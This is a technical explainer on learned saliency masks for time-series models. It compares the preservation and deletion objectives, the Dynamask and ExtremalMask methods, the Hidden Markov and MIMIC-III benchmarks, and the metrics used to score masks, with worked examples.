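# Learned masks for explaining time-series models: preserving versus deleting the prediction

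## What a saliency mask for a time series is and how it is scored

A saliency mask is an array of numbers that marks which parts of an input a trained machine-learning model relied on for a particular prediction. Masks come from image classification, where they mark regions of a picture. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, adapted them to multivariate time series, which record several quantities over time, such as the vital signs of a patient in intensive care. A model's output from such a record might be an 80% risk of death, with no explanation. The mask should show whether that prediction was based on the last hour's blood pressure, a two-day-old laboratory result, or a combination of the two.

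Researchers learn such masks in two ways. In the preservation game, they replace as much of the input as they can while keeping the prediction largely unchanged, to find inputs that are sufficient for it. In the deletion game, they replace as little as they can while changing the prediction substantially, to find inputs that are necessary for it. Crabbé and van der Schaar's Dynamask uses the preservation game by default, as does its successor ExtremalMask, which Enguehard presented in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023). It is hard to judge whether this default suits temporal data without knowing how researchers score masks.

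### Masking as replacement

The trained model $f$ takes an input $X$, a table with $T$ rows for the time steps and $d$ columns for the features. The entry $x_{t,i}$ is the value of feature $i$ at time $t$. Depending on the task, $f$ returns one output for the whole series or one at every step. A mask $M$ is a table of the same shape as $X$, with every entry $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1. A value near 1 marks $x_{t,i}$ as important for the prediction $f(X)$, and a value near 0 marks it as irrelevant. The mask explains the prediction for that input only, so each input needs its own mask.

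A recurrent network expects $d$ numbers at every time step, so nobody can simply take one out. Something has to stand in its place. *ShapeX* (2025), a paper on a related method, gives the usual recipe, which for a table of several features reads

$$x'_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1-m_{t,i})\,b_{t,i}$$

where $b_{t,i}$ is the replacement value: zero, an average, or noise. If a patient's heart rate is 120, the replacement is 80 and the mask entry is 0.25, the model receives 90. One then runs $f$ on the altered table and compares the output with the original. The altered input changes smoothly with every mask entry, so gradient descent can adjust all the entries together, provided $f$ is differentiable. Other methods use fixed masks, which cover one time step or one segment at a time. A learned mask has the advantage that it can settle on a combination of inputs that no one-at-a-time test would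 reveal.

### What makes time series difficult

The most obvious difficulty is size. Forty-eight hourly readings of 31 features make 1,488 inputs, and a heat map with 1,488 cells is hard to read even when it is correct. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore want a mask to select no more inputs than the explanation needs, and to keep its entries close to 0 or 1. They point out that a method that flags 90% of the inputs does not help people interpret the prediction.

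The inputs also depend on one another. Crabbé and van der Schaar illustrate this with a toy trading model that recommends selling just after a price peak and buying just after a trough. The model needs three consecutive prices to recognise a peak, and a method that treats each time step as a separate feature loses that context. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) observed in *What went wrong and when?* that successive measurements are correlated, so removing one does not remove its effect. In their tests, they replaced each removed measurement by carrying the previous one forward.

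The choice of replacement value also matters. On standardised data, where each feature has mean zero, replacing a reading with zero sets it to the dataset average. If a patient's blood pressure has been low all night, a zero inserts a normal reading, which is itself information. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested nine constants between −2 and 2, along with noise, local averages and other substitutes, on four datasets and two network architectures. The constant that worked best varied with the dataset and the network. Replacing highly ranked points also often changed the predictions for one class while barely changing those for the other. They hypothesise that a classifier may learn to associate a constant with one class, in which case replacing an important point with that constant strengthens the prediction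 it was supposed to weaken.

Local averages have a different weakness because they can disrupt patterns in the series. Enguehard illustrates this with a series of regular spikes that ends in a larger one. A regular spike in the middle probably does not matter to the model, but smoothing it away breaks the regular pattern. The output may change as a result, which makes the spike look important. Enguehard argues that blurring makes more sense for images because their information is mostly local, while a time series can have dependencies that span its whole length.

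All of these replacements risk producing an off-distribution input, which is an altered series unlike any in the model's training data. The model's output on such a series may reveal little about its normal behaviour. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) treats this as a critical flaw of perturbation methods in general. The problem arises both in learning the mask and, on real data, in scoring it, because both steps involve replacing values.

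### The Hidden Markov benchmark

Two tests recur in this literature, one on synthetic data and one on clinical data. Both go back to Tonekaboni and colleagues, and *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) used both datasets five years later.

The synthetic test relies on a data generator whose inner workings the experimenter knows. A hidden Markov model is a random process with an unobserved state that can change from step to step and that governs what an observer sees. Here the state $s_t$ is 0 or 1, and the series starts in either with probability 0.5. Both Tonekaboni and colleagues and Crabbé and van der Schaar print the transition probabilities as

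$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. The two rows are identical, so on the printed figures the next state does not depend on the current one, and state 1 holds at about nine steps in ten.

At each of $T = 200$ steps the generator draws three features from a normal distribution. Their means are (0.1, 1.6, 0.5) in state 0 and (−0.1, −0.4, −1.5) in state 1. Every feature has variance 0.8, and the only covariance in each state is 0.01, so within a state the features are almost independent. The generator then draws a binary label $y_t$, which equals 1 with probability

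$$p_t = \begin{cases} 1/(1+e^{-x_{2,t}}) & \text{if } s_t = 0 \\ 1/(1+e^{-x_{3,t}}) & \text{if } s_t = 1 \end{cases}$$

The label depends on feature 2 in state 0 and on feature 3 in state 1, but never on feature 1. When the relevant feature is at its mean, the label is 1 with probability about 0.83 in state 0 and 0.18 in state 1.

Crabbé and van der Schaar generate 1,000 such series, train on 800 and keep 200 for testing. They use a recurrent network with one layer of 200 gated recurrent units (GRUs), cells that carry information from one step to the next. The network receives the three features but not the state, and predicts the label at every step. They then fit a mask to each test series and repeat the whole experiment five times.

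The definition of which inputs are truly important has changed since 2020. Tonekaboni and colleagues counted an input as important only at the moments when the state changed. Crabbé and van der Schaar counted 200 of the 600 inputs in a series as relevant, reasoning that exactly one feature determines the label at every step. Both rules describe how the data were generated and don't show what the network learned. Jang and colleagues object that the network may not rely on the inputs that produced the label, so a mask faithful to a network that relies on other inputs would score lower.

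### The MIMIC-III mortality task

MIMIC-III is a freely accessible database of de-identified records from about 40,000 intensive-care patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model takes 48 hours of a patient's record as input and estimates the probability of death. Enguehard describes the target as death in hospital, while Tonekaboni and colleagues describe it as death within the next 48 hours. The 31 features are age, gender, ethnicity, 8 vital signs and 20 laboratory measurements. Crabbé and van der Schaar again use a network with 200 GRU cells.

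Crabbé and van der Schaar prepare the data as Tonekaboni and colleagues did. They average the measurements within each hour, standardise every feature, and drop patients who lack some feature for the entire 48 hours, which leaves 22,988 admissions. Gaps remain because nobody draws blood every hour. They fill a missing vital sign with a mean value and a missing laboratory result with the last known one. A potassium level measured once may therefore fill many cells of the table, and a mask that hides one copy leaves the others visible.

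Nobody knows which of the 1,488 inputs the network used for a given patient, so a mask cannot be checked against a correct answer. The clinical test instead alters the input according to the mask and measures how much the output changes.

### Scores when the relevant inputs are known

On the synthetic data a mask is a graded guess at a yes-or-no answer. Pick a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and count every input with a mask value of at least $\tau$ as selected. Precision is the share of selected inputs that are truly relevant. Recall is the share of truly relevant inputs that the mask selects. With $A$ for the relevant set and $\hat{A}(\tau)$ for the selected set, Crabbé and van der Schaar define

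$$P(\tau) = \frac{|A \cap \hat{A}(\tau)|}{|\hat{A}(\tau)|}, \qquad R(\tau) = \frac{|A \cap \hat{A}(\tau)|}{|A|}$$

$$\text{AUP} = \int_0^1 P(\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad \text{AUR} = \int_0^1 R(\tau)\,d\tau$$

AUP and AUR are the areas under the precision and recall curves. They range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Both are still in use, for example in *CoLaX*, a November 2026 paper on explaining time-series classifiers.

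A useless mask that equals 1 everywhere has an AUR of 1 on the Hidden Markov benchmark. Its AUP is one third, because a third of the inputs are relevant. Both scores depend on the size of the mask values as well as their order. A mask with the value 0.4 on every relevant input and 0 on the rest ranks the inputs perfectly, but its AUR is only 0.4, because it selects nothing at thresholds above 0.4. Precision at those thresholds is zero divided by zero, so the software has to adopt a convention. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which *CoLaX* also reports, treats precision as a function of recall and so depends only on the ranking.

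This sensitivity to scale affects comparisons between methods. Many explanation methods produce raw importance scores, which Crabbé and van der Schaar shift and rescale into masks. One extreme score then pushes all the others towards 0, which lowers the AUR even if the ranking is good.

Crabbé and van der Schaar add two scores of their own, borrowed from information theory. For a set $A$ of inputs, the mask information and the mask entropy are

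$$I_M(A) = -\sum_{(t,i)\in A} \ln(1-m_{t,i})$$

$$S_M(A) = \sum_{(t,i)\in A} h(m_{t,i}), \qquad h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Information grows as mask values approach 1. Entropy is highest when values are 0.5, which leaves open whether an input matters, and falls to zero when every value is 0 or 1. Their example shows why they want both measures. One mask over ten inputs has three values of 0.9 and seven of 0, and another has all ten values at 0.5. Both have an information of about 6.9, but the first has an entropy of about 0.98 and the second has an entropy of 6.93. This fits the intuition that the first mask singles out three inputs while the second singles out none.

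On the benchmark, information and entropy are both summed over the truly relevant inputs, and high information and low entropy count as good. Neither score penalizes a mask for also marking irrelevant inputs, so a mask of 0.999 everywhere does very well on both, and the two scores mean little without AUP. A mask of 0 everywhere has zero entropy even though it misses every relevant input. A single value of 0.999 adds 6.9 to the information, as much as either ten-input mask above, and a value of exactly 1 makes the sum infinite. For nearly binary masks, the information score therefore depends partly on how close to 1 the software allows values to get.

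### Scores when the relevant inputs are unknown

For MIMIC-III, researchers rank a patient's inputs by mask value, replace a chosen fraction, and run the model again. Enguehard's main comparison replaces the top 20%, about 298 of the 1,488 inputs, once with the patient's own average for that feature over the 48 hours and once with zero. Enguehard reports four scores, two of which come from Crabbé and van der Schaar.

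| Score | What the test does to the input | What it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Replaces the top-ranked inputs | Share of patients whose predicted class stays the same | Lower |
| Cross-entropy | Replaces the top-ranked inputs | How badly the new probabilities fit the original prediction | Higher |
| Comprehensiveness | Replaces the top-ranked inputs | Average fall in the probability of the originally predicted class | Higher |
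| Sufficiency | Keeps the top-ranked inputs and replaces all others | Average fall in the probability of the originally predicted class | Lower |

Accuracy is a misleading name because Crabbé and van der Schaar's metric compares the model's prediction with its own earlier prediction, not with which patients died. That is the right comparison for explaining a model. Tonekaboni and colleagues had instead measured how much the model's predictive performance dropped. Jang and colleagues criticise such tests because they shift the explanation from the model to the data. If the model relies on a spurious pattern, removing that pattern can improve its performance.

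Accuracy is also coarse. The predicted class changes only when the probability crosses 0.5, so a patient whose estimated risk climbs from 5% to 45% counts as unchanged. Cross-entropy reflects such shifts. Crabbé and van der Schaar define it as the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model now gives to the class it first predicted. A $q$ of 0.9 contributes 0.11, a $q$ of 0.5 contributes 0.69 and a $q$ of 0.1 contributes 2.30, so a few patients with large reversals can dominate the average. Comprehensiveness uses plain differences in probability and is less prone to this.

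Sufficiency tests whether the marked inputs are enough to support the prediction, as the preservation game does, while the other three metrics, accuracy, cross-entropy and comprehensiveness, test whether the model can make the prediction without them, as the deletion game does. At the 20% setting, sufficiency also requires replacing 80% of the record, so the risk of an off-distribution input is presumably greatest for this metric. The score can fall below zero when the model is, on average, more confident with most of the record replaced than with all of it intact. Lower scores are better, so this counts as a good result, but it could equally mean that the model is reacting to the replacement values.

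Definitions vary somewhat between papers and packages. *Time Interpret* (Enguehard, 2023) describes a software library, time_interpret, whose accuracy and cross-entropy functions can keep only the top-ranked inputs instead of replacing them. The library lets users supply their own replacement values and can give less weight to altered inputs that look like outliers. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026), a systematic review, compares three evaluation packages and finds AUP, AUR, comprehensiveness and cross-entropy only in time_interpret. It also warns that two different metrics are called sufficiency.

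Jang and colleagues raise a more basic objection to replacing many inputs at once. Suppose one input raises the probability of death by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2. Replace both and the output hardly moves, so a mask that correctly marks the pair gets no credit, while a mask that marks weaker inputs all pushing the same way scores well. Their alternative, the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), replaces the inputs one after another, from the highest-ranked down, and adds up the size of every change along the way:

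$$\text{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow}) \big\|_1$$

Here $F$ gives the vector of class probabilities and $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the input without its $k$ highest-ranked values. A higher CPD is better. A companion score, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), starts from the lowest-ranked inputs, so a good mask should produce small changes. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a method that knows the direction of each input's effect could inflate its CPD by alternating between inputs that raise the prediction and inputs that lower it.

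## The two objectives and the penalty on mask size

All of these scores measure the quality of a finished mask. To produce one, researchers choose an objective, a number that is small for a good mask, and adjust the mask entries until that number stops falling. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) wrote the objectives of both games for classifiers that recognise objects in photographs.

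### The objectives as first written

Let $x$ be the input, $m$ the mask and $\Phi(x;m)$ the altered input that the model receives. The class to explain is $c$, and $f_c$ is the score that the model gives it, usually a probability. The deletion game looks for

$$m^*_{\text{del}} = \arg\min_{m}\; \lambda\,\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

and the preservation game looks for

$$m^*_{\text{pres}} = \arg\min_{m}\; \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

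In both games, a mask entry of 1 keeps the original value and an entry of 0 replaces it. Because the entries lie between 0 and 1, the L1 norm is a plain sum, so $\lVert m\rVert_1$ measures how much of the input the mask keeps and $\lVert 1-m\rVert_1$ measures how much it replaces. A mask that keeps three inputs out of ten has a penalty of $3\lambda$ in the preservation game and $7\lambda$ in the deletion game.

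The researcher chooses $\lambda$, the change in class score needed to justify keeping or replacing one input. At $\lambda = 0.05$, keeping an input in the preservation game improves the objective only if it raises the class probability by more than five percentage points. In the deletion game, replacing an input improves the objective only if it lowers the probability by more than five points. Without the penalty, a mask that keeps every input would usually do well at preservation, and one that replaces every input would usually do well at deletion, though neither would explain the prediction.

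In their experiments, Fong and Vedaldi mostly use deletion, with blurring as the replacement. They call the face of a Pekinese dog and the upper half of a truck "minimally sufficient parts", but a deletion mask cannot show that a part is sufficient. Blurring the face may stop the network from recognising the dog even if the network could not recognise the dog from the face alone.

Time-series papers usually replace the class score with a more general prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$, which compares the output on the altered input with the original output and so also covers regression. Enguehard writes the preservation objective as $\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 + \mathcal{L}$ and the deletion objective as $\lambda\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 - \mathcal{L}$. The original deletion game can go no further once the class probability reaches zero, but if $\mathcal{L}$ is a squared error or cross-entropy, it can in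 principle grow without limit.

### Which end of the mask means "important"

With the formulas above, relevant inputs end with mask values near 1 in the preservation game and near 0 in the deletion game. Keeping them in the first game, or replacing them in the second, affects the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. If only the second of three inputs matters, the ideal preservation mask is (0, 1, 0) and the ideal deletion mask is (1, 0, 1).

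Low values in a deletion mask mark the parts of the input that matter most, so Fong and Vedaldi subtract these masks from 1 before displaying them next to other methods' heat maps. Elsewhere they use the raw values. In a test on 76 classes of animals, the average mask value was lower at the eyes than at the feet, and they conclude that eyes matter more to the network. Their printed formula for blurring is also confusing because it blurs most where $m = 1$, whereas their formulas for constants and noise alter the input most where $m = 0$. In Enguehard's restatement, the blur increases with $1-m$, which matches the other two formulas.

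The mask's direction matters for scoring because AUP and AUR treat inputs with high mask values as selected. A perfect deletion mask for a series from the Hidden Markov benchmark is 0 on the 200 relevant inputs and 1 on the other 400. Its AUP and AUR are both 0 if it is scored unchanged and both 1 if it is flipped first.

Crabbé and van der Schaar avoid the flip by building it into the objective. The deletion variant of Dynamask is

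$$\tilde{M}^*_a = \arg\min_{M}\; -\mathcal{L}_e(1-M) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_a(M)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_e$ is the prediction loss and $\mathcal{L}_a$ is a size penalty explained below. The model receives the input altered by $1-M$, so an entry of 1 now marks an input that the method replaces completely. High values mean "important" in both games. Crabbé and van der Schaar used this variant for their clinical experiment, so Dynamask's original MIMIC-III results come from deletion masks, despite its default.

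*Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also follows this convention. It gives important inputs the value 1 throughout and tests whether they are necessary by replacing exactly those inputs. Enguehard's deletion objective instead keeps the 2017 convention, so its masks need flipping before anyone computes AUP or AUR.

### One time step by hand

For example, a time step of the Hidden Markov benchmark in state 0, with each feature at its mean, has $x = (0.1,\ 1.6,\ 0.5)$. If the model has learned the true rule, the probability of label 1 is $\sigma(x_2) = 1/(1+e^{-x_2})$, which is 0.832 here. Replacing $x_2$ with zero lowers this probability by 0.332, to $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. Replacing $x_1$ or $x_3$ with zero doesn't change it.

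The table gives the value of each objective for four on/off masks, at two settings of $\lambda$. Marking $x_3$ gives the same values as marking $x_1$.

| Inputs marked as important | Preservation mask | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=0.4$ | Deletion mask | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | −0.500 | **−0.500** | (1, 1, 1) | 0.832 | **0.832** |
| $x_1$ | (1, 0, 0) | −0.400 | −0.100 | (0, 1, 1) | 0.932 | 1.232 |
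| $x_2$ | (0, 1, 0) | **−0.732** | −0.432 | (1, 0, 1) | **0.600** | 0.900 |
| All three | (1, 1, 1) | −0.532 | 0.368 | (0, 0, 0) | 0.800 | 1.700 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$ both games mark $x_2$, and at $\lambda = 0.4$ both mark nothing. Preservation keeps $x_2$ if $\lambda - 0.832 < -0.5$, and deletion replaces it if $\lambda + 0.5 < 0.832$. Both conditions simplify to $\lambda < 0.332$, so the two games switch at the same point.

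The two games choose the same mask because their objectives differ by a constant. In every row, the deletion value exceeds the preservation value by 1.332, which is the score with everything kept plus the score with everything replaced. Whichever inputs are marked, the model receives the real $x_2$ in exactly one of the two games, so the two scores always add up to 1.332. The games also agree when several inputs each add a fixed amount to the score. With on/off masks, they can disagree only when the effect of one input depends on which others are present, as it does when a series repeats its evidence.

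Learned masks can also take values between 0 and 1, and the two games then give slightly different results even in this example. At $\lambda = 0.3$ the best preservation mask has $m_2 \approx 0.69$, because the sigmoid curve flattens as $x_2$ grows and the last part of $x_2$ adds less to the score than to the penalty. The best preservation mask has a partial value of $m_2$ for any $\lambda$ between about 0.224 and 0.4. The best deletion mask always has $m_2$ at exactly 0 or 1, and still switches between them at $\lambda = 0.332$. At $\lambda = 0.3$ both masks select the right input, but the AUR for this time step would be 0.69 for preservation and 1 for the flipped deletion mask.

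But gradient descent may not find that deletion mask. If it starts from a mask of ones, a small reduction in $m_2$ raises the penalty by 0.3 per unit but lowers the score by only 0.224 per unit, so the mask does not change.

### Why the results depend on λ

The threshold of 0.332 applies only to this time step. If $x_2$ were 0.4, the score would be 0.599 and the threshold would fall to 0.099. If the model had learned the rule exactly, an on/off mask at $\lambda = 0.1$ would miss the relevant feature at about 9% of the steps, because its reading there is too close to zero to outweigh the penalty. Lowering $\lambda$ would recover some of these steps. But a real network responds at least slightly to every input, so lowering $\lambda$ would also make the mask include irrelevant ones.

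Enguehard measured this trade-off for ExtremalMask on the same benchmark, using the preservation game. The weight $\lambda_1$ multiplies the L1 penalty on the mask, and a second weight, on the replacement values, stays at 1.

| $\lambda_1$ | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A low weight retains many unimportant inputs, which lowers precision. A high weight forces most of the mask to 0, and both scores drop sharply. Enguehard uses a weight of 1 in the main experiments. That choice is easy to justify on synthetic data, where the important inputs are known, but they aren't known for MIMIC-III. The weight also doesn't carry over to a different loss. In the worked example, a weight of 1 would empty every mask, because no single input can raise the probability by more than 0.5.

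Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) complain in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* that the model's response, the size of the mask and its smoothness are "not commensurate", so different weights give different masks and there is no clear way to compare them. In the *Supplementary Materials*, they show masks from the 2017 method that miss the object entirely or look speckled, and attribute this partly to the trade-off between the L1 and smoothness terms. The comparison is loose because they fitted their own masks to one network (VGG16) and took the 2017 masks from another (GoogLeNet).

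### Fixing the size in advance

Their answer is to decide the size of the mask beforehand and let the optimisation decide only which inputs fill it. Let $a$ be the fraction of inputs to select, out of $n$. The method sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares the result with a reference vector $r_a$, which has $(1-a)n$ zeros followed by $an$ ones:

$$R_a(m) = \lVert \mathrm{vecsort}(m) - r_a \rVert^2$$

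$$m_a = \arg\max_m\; f_c(\Phi(x;m)) - \lambda R_a(m)$$

For example, with five inputs and $a = 0.4$, the mask (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.3) becomes (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9) when sorted, and the reference vector is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). The squared differences are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.01, and their sum, the penalty, is 0.31. Gradient descent reduces it by pushing the 0.9 and the 0.6 towards 1 and the other three values towards 0. With $a = 0.2$, the reference vector has a single 1, the penalty is 0.51, and the 0.6 also moves towards 0. Gradient descent still works with sorting because each sorted value passes its gradient back to the mask entry it came from.

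The L1 norm does not distinguish a sharp mask from a blurred one with the same total. The masks (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) both have a norm of 2, but their area penalties at $a = 0.4$ are 0 and 1.2. The mask (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) also has a penalty of 0, so the choice between the two sharp masks depends only on the prediction.

The formula still contains a weight $\lambda$, but it no longer controls the trade-off between mask size and the model's score. Fong and colleagues make $\lambda$ as large as the numerics allow, starting at 300 and doubling it twice during the optimisation, so that the mask meets the target size almost exactly. They argue that $\lambda$ then has little effect on the resulting mask. For the deletion game, they feed the model $\Phi(x;1-m)$ and minimise the score. Their released code, Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*,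 does the same, so a high mask value means "important" in either game. Both games can then select the same number of inputs, which is a fairer comparison than giving both the same $\lambda$.

In the worked example, with $a = 1/3$, the mask selects $x_2$ in both games, however small the effect of $x_2$ is. With $a = 2/3$, it must also select either $x_1$ or $x_3$, although neither affects the model's output. The area constraint therefore replaces the difficulty of choosing $\lambda$ with that of choosing $a$.

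Fong and colleagues handle this by trying six areas from 5% to 80% of the image and taking the smallest one whose preserved region scores at least as high as the whole image. Crabbé and van der Schaar apply the idea to time series by taking the smallest $a$ for which the prediction loss falls below a threshold $\varepsilon$, and call the result an extremal mask. The threshold must still be chosen, but it sets how closely to reproduce the prediction, which is easier to reason about than a penalty per input. On the Hidden Markov benchmark, the resulting masks had 32% of their entries above 0.5, close to the one third of inputs that are truly relevant.

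Enguehard objects that it is unclear how to choose $a$ on complex data, and that tuning it takes a lot of computation because each candidate value requires training another mask. ExtremalMask therefore returns to the L1 penalty, which brings back the dependence on $\lambda$ shown above.

### What happens as the area grows

Fixing the area also lets researchers see how the score changes as the mask gets larger. Fong and colleagues plot this as two curves for a photograph of a porcupine. The preservation curve gives the class score when everything outside the selected region is blurred, and the deletion curve gives the score when only the selected region is blurred.

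At an area of about 15%, the preserved region already scores higher than the complete photograph. At about 20%, blurring the selected region lowers the score about as much as blurring the whole picture. For this image, a fifth of the pixels is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the prediction. However, both curves use the same family of masks $m_a$, so the plot does not show whether a mask optimised for deletion would have selected the same fifth.

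They also checked how often a larger preserved region scores at least as high as a smaller one, up to the smallest sufficient area. This held for 98.45% of the images in the ImageNet validation set, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The result supports using preservation on images, where showing more of the object generally adds evidence. We can infer little from it about a time series in which some readings count against the predicted class, because revealing those readings would lower the score.

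The paper also includes a hybrid game, which maximises $f_c(\Phi(x;m)) - f_c(\Phi(x;1-m))$. A good mask here must keep the score high when the model receives only the selected inputs and low when it receives everything else.

### Penalties based on a target probability

Two methods from 2026 control size differently. A network outputs a probability $\pi_{t,i}$ that each mask entry is 1, and the penalty measures how far these probabilities are from a fixed target $r$:

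$$\sum_{t,i}\left[\pi_{t,i}\ln\frac{\pi_{t,i}}{r} + (1-\pi_{t,i})\ln\frac{1-\pi_{t,i}}{1-r}\right]$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Ma and colleagues use it to prevent the trivial mask that keeps everything. With $r = 0.1$, the penalty is 2.30 for an entry that is certainly 1 and 0.11 for one that is certainly 0, which discourages marking inputs.

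TimeX++, the method proposed in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, uses $r = 0.1$ when it searches for changes that would alter the prediction, but $r = 0.5$ by default when it explains the existing one. At $r = 0.5$, the penalty no longer favours small masks, because it is 0.69 for a mask entry of either 0 or 1 and zero for an entry of 0.5. If the masks still come out small and sharp, some other part of the method must be responsible.

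### The penalty on jumps in time

None of these size penalties takes account of where the selected inputs lie. Someone reading a patient's record would probably rather see one three-hour stretch of blood pressure marked than three scattered hours. Crabbé and van der Schaar offer an optional term for this, which adds up the changes between neighbouring time steps within each feature:

$$\mathcal{L}_c(M) = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{d} |m_{t+1,i} - m_{t,i}|$$

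For one feature over five hours, the mask (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) has a jump penalty of 4 and (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) has a penalty of 2, although both select two hours. The mask (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) has a penalty of 1, because a block at the end of the record has just one edge. The jump penalty therefore slightly biases the mask towards the first and last hours. Swapping $M$ for $1-M$ leaves the penalty unchanged, so it works the same way in both games.

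The idea comes from work on images, where Fong and Vedaldi used it for a different reason. They found that optimising their objective strongly tended to produce artifacts, finely structured masks that fooled the network without covering the object. In one photograph, the mask formed sharp patterns in the sky when it should have covered a pole. They made such patterns harder to form by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, using a coarse mask and applying small random shifts.

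The usual reason for a jump penalty on time-series masks is a belief about the data. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe the term as a prior belief or a preference of the user, while *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* justifies a similar penalty on the grounds that meaningful features typically occupy contiguous segments. The Hidden Markov benchmark does not fit that belief. With the printed transition probabilities, the state changes about 36 times in 200 steps, and each change moves the relevant input from one feature to the other. The correct mask would have a jump penalty of about 72, while a mask that marked feature 3 throughout would have a penalty of zero and still be right at nine steps in ten.

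## Fitting a mask to a time series, with fixed and with learned replacement values

Dynamask (Crabbé and van der Schaar) and ExtremalMask (Enguehard) both fit a new mask to each series by gradient descent, leaving the weights of the model they explain unchanged. They differ mainly in where the replacement values come from. Dynamask computes them with a fixed rule and learns only the mask. ExtremalMask trains a small network to produce them at the same time as it learns the mask.

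### Dynamask's three replacement rules

All three rules pull a reading towards an average of the same feature at nearby times. The moving-average rule uses the mixture given earlier, with this average as the replacement value:

$$\mu_{t,i} = \frac{x_{t-W,i} + \dots + x_{t,i} + \dots + x_{t+W,i}}{2W+1}$$

The average covers the reading itself and $W$ steps on either side of it. The past-only rule uses the same mixture, but averages only the current reading and the $W$ readings before it. In the temporal Gaussian blur, the mask value sets how widely the rule averages:

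$$x'_{t,i} = \frac{\sum_{t'} x_{t',i}\;g(t-t')}{\sum_{t'} g(t-t')}, \qquad g(k) = e^{-k^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = \sigma_{\max}(1-m_{t,i})$$

As $m$ approaches 1, the bell curve narrows until it covers only the reading itself, so the reading stays the same. At $m = 0$, the curve has its full width $\sigma_{\max}$.

Suppose a patient's heart rate over five hours is 80, 82, 120, 84 and 81. The table gives the value that the model receives in place of the 120 when $W = 1$ and $\sigma_{\max} = 1$.

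| Mask value | Gaussian blur | Moving average | Past-only average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 112.1 | 107.7 | 110.5 |
| 0 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 101 |

The past-only rule matters for models that make a prediction at every step. The network in the Hidden Markov benchmark processes the series forwards, so its prediction at step 50 normally cannot depend on step 51. A two-sided average at step 50 includes the value from step 51, so it gives the network information from the future.

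None of the rules removes a reading completely, because each average includes the reading it replaces. In the table, the 120 still makes up 40% of the fully blurred value, a third of the moving average and half of the past-only average. A larger window reduces this share, to about 5% for the moving average and 9% for the past-only average when $W = 10$.

Blurring can also preserve information that the mask is supposed to remove, because neighbouring readings are often similar. The Hidden Markov benchmark is mostly in state 1, where feature 3 determines the label and averages −1.5. The readings around it average about −1.3. Blurring a typical reading with $\sigma_{\max} = 1$ therefore changes it from −1.5 to about −1.38, and a model that had learned the true rule would raise its probability of label 1 only from 0.18 to 0.20. Replacing the same reading with zero would raise the probability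 to 0.5. The blur removes only part of the difference between a reading and its surroundings. If the surroundings are informative too, the preservation game can replace a relevant input with almost no change in the prediction.

### Fitting a single mask

In the preservation game, Dynamask minimises the sum of the prediction loss, the area penalty and the optional penalty on jumps in time:

$$\mathcal{L}(M) = \mathcal{L}_e(M) + \lambda_a\,\mathcal{L}_a(M) + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_c(M)$$

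The procedure for one series and one target area $a$ is short:

1. Set every entry of the mask to 0.5.
2. Build the altered series with the chosen replacement rule, run the model on it, and compute $\mathcal{L}(M)$ and its gradient with respect to the mask.
3. Update a running step $V \leftarrow \alpha V - \eta\,\nabla_M \mathcal{L}$ and add it to the mask. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\alpha$ is the momentum, the fraction of the previous step that carries over.
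4. Set any entry below 0 to 0 and any entry above 1 to 1.
5. Multiply $\lambda_a$ by $\delta^{1/N}$, where $N$ is the number of repetitions, and return to step 2.

The printed algorithm has a plus sign in the update, which is presumably a misprint because it would increase the loss. Momentum speeds up progress when the gradient keeps pointing the same way. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the steps grow to ten times the size they would be without momentum.

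Over $N$ repetitions, the size weight $\lambda_a$ grows by a factor of $\delta$. Crabbé and van der Schaar let it grow up to a thousandfold, though they use a factor of 100 on the Hidden Markov benchmark. If the weight grows a thousandfold over 1,000 repetitions, it increases by 0.7% each time and doubles about every 100 repetitions.

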